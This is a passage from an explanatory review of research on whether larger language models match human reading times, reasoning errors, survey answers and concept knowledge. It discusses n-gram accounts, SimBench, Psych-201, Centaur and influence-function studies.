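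The argument explains why readers might make limited use of the most recent word, but not why they would ignore the words before it, which they have had more time to understand. A bigram model does the reverse, using the most recent word and ignoring everything earlier. Michaelov and Levy accept that earlier context can affect reading, but they think its effect is hard to detect in ordinary texts, which aren't designed to be difficult at particular points. One of their own results also fits the argument poorly. The earliest responses should have had the least time to use context, yet the length of the first fixation, their earliest measure, followed Pythia's similarity to trigrams more closely than its similarity to bigrams.

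### A cause or a shared history

Checkpoints from the same training run aren't independent, and many properties of a model change after two billion tokens. Any other property that peaks then would also correlate almost perfectly with the fit to reading times. Testing the n-gram account requires cases in which similarity to n-grams changes and the other properties don't, or the reverse.

In the largest of the Chinese models that Zhu and colleagues trained, the encyclopedia passages had both the largest fall in correlation with trigram surprisal (0.32 from its peak to the end of training) and the largest loss of fit to reading times. On the novel and the news reports, the correlation fell by the same amount, 0.19. But the fit hardly declined on the novel, while it fell by about a quarter or more on the news reports. So a weaker correlation with trigram surprisal isn't enough to make the fit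 worse.

The n-gram counts came from Chinese Wikipedia and seem to suit the novel less well than the other texts, but this probably doesn't explain why the trends differed. Trigram surprisal was about equally related to total reading time in all three datasets, with correlations of 0.42 for the novel, 0.47 for the news and 0.39 for the encyclopedia. If dependence on short n-grams decided which models fit best, the three datasets should have shown similar trends.

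In *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) trained small Transformers, with about 14 million parameters, on 10 million or 100 million words. In half of the models, they made the influence of earlier tokens fade with distance but kept the most recent ten or so fully available. Each of these models was paired with one that had the same random initial weights and training order but no fading.

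The fading models predicted text slightly better. Their accuracy on BLiMP's sentence pairs rose by 1.0 percentage point with the smaller training set and 2.3 with the larger. But they fit reading times worse in both Natural Stories and the Dundee editorials, after controls for word length and frequency. If reading times mainly reflect local statistics, the fading models' stronger reliance on nearby words should have improved the fit.

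Thamma and Heilbron's experiment shows that a model can get better at predicting text and worse at predicting reading times without training on billions of tokens. It also suggests that superhuman memory for rare words is not the only cause of a poor fit, since the fading models did not underestimate reading times for rare words as that account predicts. The experiment does not directly test the n-gram account, because Thamma and Heilbron did not measure how closely their models followed bigrams, and ten tokens is a much longer window than two or three words. Two other studies found that weakening distant context improved the fit to reading times. In one, the researchers chose the strength of the fading to fit the reading times, and in the other, it varied among attention heads, so some heads could still use distant words.

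A more decisive experiment would leave the trained model alone and mix its probabilities with bigram probabilities:

q(w) = (1 − λ) × p_model(w) + λ × p_bigram(w)

If the n-gram account is right, a moderate λ should improve the fit for large models more than for small ones, even after controls for length and frequency.

### How one change could produce opposite trends

The n-gram account suggests a broader hypothesis. As models grow, they move away from short n-grams towards predictions that use the whole context, and human measures differ in how much they depend on each. In a simple version, both the human measure and the model's surprisal are mixtures of the same two ingredients:

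human measure = a × short + (1 − a) × full

model surprisal = (1 − t) × short + t × full

Here "short" is a word's surprisal given only the last word or two, and "full" is its surprisal given everything before it, both rescaled to the same spread. Each human measure has a fixed a, while t rises as models grow or train longer. The model fits the human measure perfectly when t = 1 − a and less well when t is lower or higher.

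The table shows the correlations for an invented case in which the two ingredients correlate at 0.5.

| | Small model (t = 0.2) | Medium model (t = 0.5) | Large model (t = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure that depends mostly on short sequences (a = 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Measure that depends mostly on full context (a = 0.2) | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The same three models become less human-like on one measure and more human-like on the other. Reading times would belong in the upper row, and sentence completions and the N400 in the lower one. Typical colours are harder to place, because when the prompt contained no examples, larger models generally agreed more with both people and the counts. Judgments about colour may depend on something other than these two ingredients.

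The hypothesis is useful only if researchers decide in advance whether a measure depends on full context or on short sequences. Otherwise, they could attribute any rising trend to full context and any falling trend to short sequences. The independent evidence agrees with the hypothesis for sentence completions, where people's answers follow 5-gram scores only weakly and larger models match the answers better. It does not agree for Chinese reading times, where three datasets with similar n-gram correlations showed different trends.

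The hypothesis also predicts that larger models should no longer do worse once researchers add unigram, bigram and trigram surprisal to the baseline regression, because those predictors would supply the "short" ingredient for every model. If larger models still did worse, some other difference between large and small models would have to be responsible. Michaelov and Levy cite earlier work in which adding unigram and bigram surprisal improved the regressions more as the language models got better. The hypothesis predicts this result, but the result doesn't establish that the disadvantage of larger models disappears.

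Lin and Schuler found that larger models predict fMRI responses less well, even though fMRI is a slow measure. If slow responses reflect the full context because there is time to use it, larger models should predict them better. But the fMRI signal combines early and late processing, so it could still depend heavily on short sequences. Researchers could check this by measuring how well n-gram surprisal predicts the same recordings. If it predicts them poorly and larger models still fit worse, a move away from short n-grams can't explain the decline.

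## Choices, survey answers and reasoning errors in larger models

People fall for trick questions, choose inconsistently between gambles and disagree about politics. To behave like people, a language model has to reproduce these mistakes and disagreements as well as the right answers, so it can become less human-like by becoming more accurate. Models' own answers tend to become more like people's as the models approach human accuracy, and can become less similar once the models exceed it. But larger models have mostly kept getting better at predicting people's answers.

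### Catching up with people and passing them

In an invented example, 60% of people answer a two-option question correctly, and three models of increasing size answer it correctly 30%, 60% and 95% of the time. One measure of the gap is the total variation distance:

distance = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

P(a) is the share of people who choose answer a, and Q(a) is the model's share. Another measure is the average surprisal of people's answers under the model.

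| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 30% | 60% | 95% |
| Distance from people | 0.30 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Average surprisal of people's answers | 1.25 bits | 0.97 bits | 1.77 bits |

Accuracy rises with model size, but agreement with people rises and then falls. The large model does worst on surprisal because it assigns only 5% probability to an answer that 40% of people choose. A researcher who tested only the first two models would conclude that scaling makes models more human-like, while one who tested only the last two would conclude that it makes them less so.

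A model can be as accurate as people without behaving like them. It could get 60% of a set of questions right by solving the ones that people find hard and failing the ones they find easy. Studies that compare wrong answers are therefore more informative than those that compare only scores.

The fall also depends on the task in the prompt. If the task is to estimate how many people would choose each option, a model that can pick the right answer could still estimate that only 60% of people would pick it.

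### Human-like mistakes

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022), an early study of OpenAI's models, shows the clearest rise and fall. It used 150 puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. Many people answer that the camera costs $0.40, but the right answer is $0.20. The puzzles were new versions of well-known ones, so a model could not simply reproduce a published solution.

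| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3, babbage | 15% | under 5% |
| GPT-3, curie | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-3, davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smaller models mostly gave evasive or irrelevant answers, and their few correct ones seem to have come from repeating a number in the question. The davinci models parsed the puzzles well enough to give the tempting wrong answer, and they gave it more often than people did. The chat models that followed mostly avoided this mistake.

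The chat models usually wrote out their working, but this explains at most part of the change. When Hagendorff and colleagues told ChatGPT-4 to give only a short answer, it still got 88% right and gave the tempting answer in only 10% of cases. Telling davinci-003 to use algebra cut its tempting answers from 80% to 29%, but raised its correct answers only to 28%.

Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, tested base models from Google's PaLM 2 family, so post-training could not affect the comparison. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, such as "all bakers are artists" and "some bakers are chemists". Syllogisms take 64 forms, and 27 of them have a valid conclusion. On those 27, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time. The two largest models beat people, though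 the largest was slightly less accurate than the second-largest.

The second-largest model also matched the spread of people's answers best. As in the invented example, its higher accuracy should have made the match worse, but Eisape and colleagues suggest that a closer match elsewhere, including in its errors, made up for this. Told that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, people overwhelmingly conclude, wrongly, that no artists are chemists. Only 3% give the valid conclusion, that some chemists are not artists. Larger models were somewhat more prone to such confident mistakes, and their pattern of mistakes correlated more strongly with people's.

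The models were much less human-like on the other 37 forms, where the right answer is that nothing follows. People are reluctant to give that answer, but the models almost never gave it, at least with the prompt used in the main tests. Comparing overall scores alone can hide such differences. Meta's Llama 2 models were close to people in overall accuracy but failed on some syllogisms that people find easy.

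*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines only the kinds of mistakes that 38 models made. Its test is based on a theory that people treat a premise as a question with several possible answers and discard some of them too early. Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. In earlier research, 60% of people accepted that Mary must have an ace, but Sally's king doesn't rule out John having a queen.

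The researchers generated 383 problems for which the theory predicts a mistake of this sort. Models that users rated higher were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their errors was the predicted kind (a correlation of 0.36). That share also correlated with training computation, at 0.49 among the 19 models with available estimates. Reversing the order of the premises made many models commit fewer of these fallacies, as it does with people.

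These correlations are modest, and the models differed in much more than size. Richardson and colleagues also compared the models' errors with a theory's predictions rather than with people's answers to the same problems. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested both people and models, and found that changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem could raise or lower accuracy in both. The pattern of errors was similar across many models. So newer models still make human-like errors, though no longer on the older puzzles.

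### Predicting how a population will answer

Opinion surveys have no right answers, so a model can't become less human-like by solving them. The aim is to match the share of people who choose each option. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets covering political surveys, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, gambles and factual questions, with participants from more than 130 countries. They scored each prediction by its distance from the human answers:

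score = 100 × (1 − distance from people / average distance between people and equal shares)

"Equal shares" means giving every option the same probability, and the average covers all questions in the same dataset. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one as accurate as equal shares scores about 0. In the invented example, if the dataset's average distance were 0.25, the three models would score −20, 100 and −40.

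Hu and colleagues tested 45 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. In the four families with several sizes, scores generally rose by a roughly similar number of points each time model size doubled. Among instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, the score was −12.0 at 3 billion parameters, 23.8 at 32 billion and 27.6 at 72 billion. The base models improved more slowly, from 12.3 at 32 billion to 13.3 at 72 billion.

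The scores do not fall at the largest sizes, probably because the prompts asked the post-trained models to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each option. Knowing more about the world helps with that. Across eight models, the scores correlated strongly (0.94) with results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning.

However, letting models reason longer before answering did not consistently improve their scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 with extended reasoning, and GPT-4.1's fell from 34.6 to 33.1 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Two other models improved slightly. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberate reasoning makes models overestimate how rational people are.

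The models did best on surveys of opinions and attitudes and worse on choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. Even the leading models often scored below 0 on questionnaires about manipulative behaviour and conspiracy theories, and on ratings of jokes. Scores also fell when the prompt specified a group, by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are but only 1.2 for groups defined by gender. The researchers selected questions on which groups differ most, which partly explains the size of these drops.

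### What post-training changes

Post-training made SimBench predictions better or worse depending on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by normalised entropy:

disagreement = −Σ P(a) log P(a) / log k

Here k is the number of options. Disagreement is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if people divide equally among the options. Across 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training raised the score by as much as 40 points on the questions where people agreed most. The gain fell to zero at a disagreement of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a two-option question. Above that, post-training lowered the score.

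The likely reason is that preference training rewards the responses that raters like best, so it concentrates probability on fewer answers than next-word training does. Hu and colleagues estimate that this narrowing subtracted 1.7 points on average, while other effects of post-training, probably including better instruction-following, added 6.5.

But they measured the two kinds of model differently. For base models, they used the probability of each option as the next token, and for post-trained models, the percentages that the model wrote out. Choosing the method that suited each kind makes sense for finding the best predictor, but it means that the comparison reflects the difference in method as well as post-training.

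In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues used token probabilities for both kinds. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants in hundreds of experiments, including the grammaticality judgments from Dentella and colleagues' 2023 study. Each record is a transcript of one participant's whole session, and the model predicts each response from everything before it.

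Base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families matched people's responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison, at all sizes. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning. These effects are small, and they were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. The post-trained models' top-ranked answer also matched people's responses less often than the base models' did, which would not happen if the post-trained models were simply too certain of people's most common answer.

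Binz and colleagues also compared four generations of Qwen. The base models became better at predicting people's responses, but instruction tuning made predictions worse, by 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Testing only the instruction-tuned versions would therefore underestimate how much the base models had improved. Describing the participant's age, nationality and other characteristics in the prompt made almost no difference to predictions of individual responses.

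Economic games help explain why post-training raised many SimBench scores but worsened the predictions in Psych-201. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used 120 pairs of base and post-trained models to predict about 10,000 decisions in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money. The base model predicted people's decisions better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. When both models received the same prompt, the base model was still the better predictor about five times as often as the post-trained model.

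The advantage depended on whether earlier rounds had been played. In the first round of bargaining, the post-trained model won 61 comparisons and the base model won 32. From the second round on, the base model won 82 and the post-trained model won 4. Post-trained models also did better on games with only one round (57 to 14) and on choices between lotteries (62 to 28).

Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training moves models' predictions towards what people ought to do. In one-round games, people's choices follow the standard game-theoretic solution fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.62, and post-trained models' predictions were closer to that solution than base models'. In longer games, people also retaliate, return favours and remember who misled them. SimBench uses single questions, whereas a Psych-201 transcript contains a person's earlier responses. This resembles the difference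 between one-round and longer games, and it probably contributes to the conflict between those two studies.

The base models' advantage in correlation grew with size. In bargaining, it was 0.22 for models with under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. Post-training therefore matters more in larger models, at least in these games. The participants' opponents were language models or followed strategies derived from GPT-4, and people might behave differently with human opponents.

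### Training a model on human experiments

Researchers can also post-train a model specifically to predict human behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made Centaur by training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The training adjusted a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number, and trained the model to predict only people's responses, not the instructions around them.

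For people left out of the training data, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the response they chose, compared with 56% for the original Llama. It also beat specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers had one. It kept its advantage over Llama when the researchers changed the story around a task, added a third option to a two-option gambling task, or used logic questions of a kind missing from its training.

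Model size seems to matter for this last ability. A version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama predicted people's behavior well in experiments similar to its training data, but less reliably in new ones. Comparing only two sizes is not enough to establish a trend.

Centaur's critics accept that it predicts well but dispute what this means. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur beat specialised models even when the prompt left out the task and kept only the person's earlier choices. Someone who has pressed the left key nine times will often press it again, whatever the experiment is about. In other tests without the choice history, Centaur did worse than specialised models. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered Centaur's input, in one case by inserting the instruction "Please choose option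 A", and concluded that it is fundamentally limited in understanding instructions. Ding told Live Science that Centaur resembled a student who learns tricks for an exam without understanding the material.

Science (2025) reported other critics' objections that Centaur can recall far more digits than any person could and respond faster than humanly possible. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks the basic limits of human cognition, and that even with those limits, its successful predictions would not explain behaviour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether matching people's behaviour shows that a model shares their mental processes.

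Later tests partly address the objection about shortcuts. In the Psych-201 study, Centaur predicted responses in experiments outside its training data better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Those transcripts also contain earlier choices, so a shortcut based on choice history could still explain some of the gain. SimBench uses single questions without this history, and Centaur beat the base Llama there too, but it scored only 8.5, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama. Centaur has therefore learned something that carries over to new tasks, but its advantage shrinks or disappears when it has no record of the person's earlier behaviour. None of these tests addresses the objection that prediction is not explanation.

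### Why commercial models hide the effect of size

Commercial chatbots, which most people use, are poorly suited to measuring the effect of size because companies often keep the number of parameters secret. Google identified the PaLM 2 models only by labels from XXS to L, so Eisape and colleagues could put them in order but not tell how much larger each one was. Researchers often can't even rank models from different companies by size.

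Post-training and reasoning also change from one commercial model to the next. Suppose the medium and large models in the invented example were successive chatbots, and the newer one had more post-training and reasoned before answering. Its size, its extra post-training or its reasoning could have raised its accuracy from 60% to 95% and moved it away from people. The same uncertainty applies to the drop in tempting answers between davinci-003 and ChatGPT-4.

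SimBench isolated the effect of reasoning by testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without it. Isolating the effect of post-training requires comparing a model with its base version. Companies rarely release base versions of their commercial systems, so Shapira and colleagues had to leave those systems out. Even open model families are becoming harder to use for this comparison. The best predictor in the Psych-201 study was the older 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and the newest Qwen generations have no public base versions at the larger sizes.

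## Knowledge of the world or longer patterns in text

The largest models in the colour study agreed with people even where the counts of short word sequences pointed to another colour. These models may have learned what bananas and lemons are like, or they may have learned longer stretches of text in which the right colour appears. Either would produce the same answers. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained only on text can know what a banana is like, and nobody seems to have run the experiment that would show which explanation is right.

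### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that no amount of text is enough to learn meaning. They distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and what people use them to convey:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and the relation M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to convey i. To understand e is to recover i. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that someone wants open. A corpus contains the expressions but not the intents, so a model trained on it has only one side of the relation.

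In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns to predict one islander's replies from patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and starts replying in that person's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", a reply that followed similar messages before. Then a bear attacks the islander, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it can't connect the words with sticks and bears.

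Bender and Koller say that listening for longer wouldn't help the octopus, because people keep finding new things to say about new situations and it would have to memorise endlessly many replies. They accept that models learn "some reflection of meaning", such as which words are similar, and that a model could learn more from text combined with other information, such as photographs.

The bear example has turned out to be a poor prediction. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea for help, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give usable advice. But chatbots have also had post-training, and many have been trained on images, so the argument doesn't strictly apply to them.

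The colour result doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument either. An octopus that had intercepted enough messages could reply that bananas are yellow and still be unable to pick out the yellow object from a row of real ones. Bender and Koller care about the second ability.

### Meaning from relations among concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply that Bender and Koller assume rather than show that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and things in the world. "Justice" has no object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one, yet both mean something. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on what stamps look like. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass or larger than a house, and they would still be stamps if people paid for them and attached them to letters for delivery.

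On this view, a word's meaning comes mostly from its conceptual role, which is how the concept it expresses relates to other concepts, such as payment and delivery. Text contains evidence of these relations because people used their concepts to write it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this with inferring a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movements, which gravity causes.

Piantadosi and Hill concede that the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, which learns language only from intercepted messages, lacks parts of a concept, including what things look like. They consider this a partial gap, like that of a person who talks about water without knowing that it is H₂O. In their view, whether a model has a particular concept depends on how its internal states relate to each other, and only experiments can show that.

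Colour is a hard case for language models because it is part of a thing's appearance, but a model might learn from text how colours relate to each other. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a test in which a model saw 60 numerical colour codes paired with their names, then had to name codes from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three guesses 36% of the time. It did equally well when the researchers rotated the colour space, which changed every pair but kept the distances and directions between colours. The model could hardly have memorised the rotated pairs, so it had probably learned something about how colours relate. It still had no access to colours themselves, since the codes are text too.

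Others argue that words can refer without the speaker having perceived anything. People can talk about the mathematician Peano without having met him, because others who used the name connect them to him. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words may refer in the same way, through the history of its training text. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that even n-gram models produce meaningful text. If so, "yellow" has its ordinary meaning in the output of a simple table of word counts as well as in PaLM's, and scaling can't be what makes a model's words refer.

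*Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Part of the dispute is about what "understand" means. A colour test can't settle that, but it could settle the narrower question of whether a model needs passages that state an object's colour or can work the colour out from passages that don't.

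### Other explanations of the colour result

Liu and colleagues suggest two ways a model could have found the colours in its training text. First, longer passages may state them. Counts of short phrases would miss an article that introduces bananas and says two sentences later that the peel turns yellow. Larger models recall more long passages, so they might just be completing text that resembles the prompt. Second, the colours may be in the code of web pages. Schloss Lab points out that this code contains colour codes, surrounded by text that describes what is on the page.

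The other explanation is that the model may have learned which colours go with the word "most", which appears in the prompt. People write about green bananas, but they seldom write that most bananas are green, so the model could ignore the misleading mentions. When Liu and colleagues removed "most" from the prompt, the accuracy of the largest GPT-3, given no examples, fell from 55.5% to 46.3%, still well above that of the corpus counts. So the word seems to explain only part of the advantage. But the shortened prompt, "It is known that bananas have the color", still calls for a general fact, and the model's answer may depend on much the same text.

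A higher correlation with people doesn't distinguish these explanations from real inference. Suppose one model recalls an article about bananas, another relies on sentences with "most", and a third infers the colour from indirect evidence. If all three rank the colours in the same order, they have the same ρ_human. People who had seen bananas wrote the corpus, so their knowledge can reach a model by any of these routes. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) notes that the same output can come from anything between simple memorisation and creative problem solving.

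### Removing the evidence and retraining

To separate the explanations, researchers would need a model whose full training text is public, such as Pythia. They would search that text for passages that mention an object and its typical colour, even if the two are as far apart as the model's context length allows. They would then delete those passages, retrain the model at several sizes and repeat the colour test. Liu and colleagues proposed searching longer contexts and taking words like "most" into account when counting, but left both to later work.

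Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, use this kind of deletion for grammar and facts. They train one model on a full corpus and another on a copy without the examples of interest. For bananas, their criterion would amount to:

full corpus: log P(yellow | prompt) > log P(green | prompt)

reduced corpus: log P(yellow | prompt) ≤ log P(green | prompt)

A complete test would compare yellow with all the other colours. If both conditions held, the model would have learned the colour from the deleted text. Deleting the text in two stages would distinguish further between the explanations.

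| What the model relies on | After deleting sentences like "most bananas are yellow" | After also deleting longer passages that state the colour |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with "most" | Accuracy falls | Little further change |
| Longer passages | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Indirect evidence, such as "bananas the colour of lemons" | Little change | Little change |

The deletions would also make "green banana" a larger share of the remaining text, which could lower accuracy by itself. The researchers would therefore need a comparison model trained with a similar number of other passages about bananas removed instead. A search for "yellow" would miss "golden", so a model that kept its accuracy might still have learned from direct statements.

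Sindlinger and colleagues summarise several related experiments. Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus, and models still learned the construction from related constructions. Patil and colleagues found that models could learn various grammatical patterns from indirect evidence. But when Oba and colleagues put invented words into the training text, models learned how to use them from direct examples and not from indirect ones.

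Facts seem to depend more on direct mentions. In two 2026 studies, removing or anonymising mentions of people or things suppressed the learning of facts about them. But another study found that models recalled some facts for which it could find no passage mentioning both parts of the fact. The proposed explanation is that some answers are common in general and that knowledge of related facts carries over.

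An object's colour is more like a fact than a rule of grammar, so deleting direct statements of it from the training text would probably make a model's answers somewhat worse. But there are only 11 colours to choose from, and similar objects often share one, so a model has more chance of working out the answer. The existing grammar experiments can't show whether larger models need direct statements less, because most used no more than about 100 million words, and even Sindlinger and colleagues' largest model trained on only 5.6 billion tokens.

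### Tracing answers to the training text

Retraining a large model for every question costs too much, so researchers use influence functions to estimate what retraining would do:

influence of z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is a training passage, θ stands for the model's parameters, and L is the loss on the passage. The quantity f is whatever the researchers want to explain, such as the log probability of "yellow" after the colour prompt. The two gradients, marked ∇, give the directions to move the parameters to change f and L. H describes how sharply the loss on the whole corpus curves, and so how far one passage can move the parameters. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7.

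Grosse and colleagues compared base models with 810 million and 52 billion parameters. In one test text, an AI assistant replies that it would prefer to "continue existing". For the small model, the 20 most influential training passages all shared short strings of tokens with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. One, about a failing coalition government, contained the phrase "continue existing". The large model's most influential passages included a scene with a spaceship's computer called Hal and a story about a man dying of thirst. They shared few words with the reply but were about survival or parting.

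The large model's answers also drew on many passages. In the eight cases plotted for it, no passage scored above 1, so none of these answers seems to have come from a single memorised text. This suggests that larger models can draw on text that is related in meaning and not just in wording.

Colours may be an exception. For simple factual questions, such as how economists measure inflation, the 100 most influential passages often contained the answer at every model size. An object's typical colour is also a simple fact, so the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models may well have relied on passages that state it.

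Another finding by Grosse and colleagues casts doubt on the n-gram counts. A passage had a significant influence only if words related to the prompt came before words related to the answer. The colour prompt names the object first, but the counts cover phrases that name the colour first. "Bananas are yellow" might therefore influence the answer much more than "green banana", even if it appears less often. A model could then depart from the published counts by following equally simple statistics of phrases that name the object first. Counting phrases in both orders would be an easy check to make before retraining any models.

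*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) found a similar difference between facts and reasoning. The study ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, as they answered 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, but almost never for the mathematical questions. The documents that influenced the mathematical answers often showed how to do that kind of calculation, and a document that influenced the answer to one question tended to influence answers to others of the same type.

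The drop from 55% to 30% might mean that larger models depend less on documents that state a fact. But only 16 of the 40 factual questions were the same for both models, and the search covered only a sample of the training text. The results for mathematics are good evidence that models can learn a method from text instead of retrieving an answer, but naming the colour of a banana doesn't require such a method.

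### How far to trust the traces

Influence scores are uncertain. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests, partly because a change in parameters doesn't always change a model's behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues found that influential passages were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or construction in question. So if a passage without the word "yellow" scores highly for the banana prompt, that doesn't show that the model inferred the colour.

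Training text may also affect small and large models more similarly than Grosse and colleagues' examples suggest. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different selections of text. Selections that improved the large models' predictions generally improved the small models' too, though the match was weaker for the smallest models on two question sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. These are average effects in fairly small models, so individual passages could still matter differently in a model with 52 billion parameters. But the results suggest a deletion experiment on small models would be a reasonable start.

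Open training data allow a more direct search. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes OLMoTrace, a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training data. In one example, it traced part of a Chinese story about a princess to the original corpus and another part to the post-training data. The tool works well for long copied strings, but for a one-word answer such as "yellow", it would return a huge number of irrelevant matches and miss any passage that expressed the same fact in other words.

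Wording also continues to affect how models represent text internally. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that shares its words but not its meaning. Both base and instruction-tuned models sometimes represent the original as more similar to the sentence with the shared words than to the paraphrase. A model can therefore learn abstract relations and still treat sentences as similar because their words overlap.

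### What people learn through their senses

If text carries some kinds of knowledge better than others, models should match people more closely on the kinds it carries well. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this by having four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 features and comparing the ratings with those of thousands of people. Seven features, such as how pleasant or exciting something is, were not tied to a particular sense or movement. Six were about how much people experience the thing through a particular sense, and five were about how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body.

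The table shows the number of features where the researchers found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other.

| | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other features (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Senses (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The two text-only models fell short of human agreement on every sensory and motor feature. The models that had also trained on images improved most on features related to vision. This supports the idea that text leaves out some of what people learn from experience.

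The comparison doesn't show that images caused the improvement, because the newer models differed from the older ones in other ways. Agreement on taste also improved, which is a reason for doubt, since people's ratings of words for taste are almost unrelated to their ratings for vision (a correlation of 0.01). GPT-3.5's agreement with people on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. Pictures of food may have helped, but GPT-4's other advantages probably did too.

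The results are also consistent with the colour study, because rating how much people experience a banana by sight is a different task from naming its colour. Xu and colleagues also cite research in which people born with limited vision respond to colour concepts much as sighted people do, so language can evidently convey a good deal about colour. Unlike a text-only model, though, these people have other senses and deal with real objects.

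Qiu (2025) reports that human-like concepts can emerge from language prediction alone. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) report that how closely models match people depends on how researchers test them. They tested 21 models on abstract words such as "justice". When the models rated words on named features, larger models agreed more with people, and the best model's correlation with people was within about 0.1 of the correlation between groups of people.

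The same models did much worse when they had to list whatever properties came to mind. Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the properties into categories, such as emotions and word associations, and compared how often models and people used each category for each word. The best correlation between a model and people was about 0.38, compared with more than 0.9 between groups of people, and larger models were not reliably better. Models listed more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. They apparently had much of the relevant knowledge but did not use it as people do unless prompted for it.
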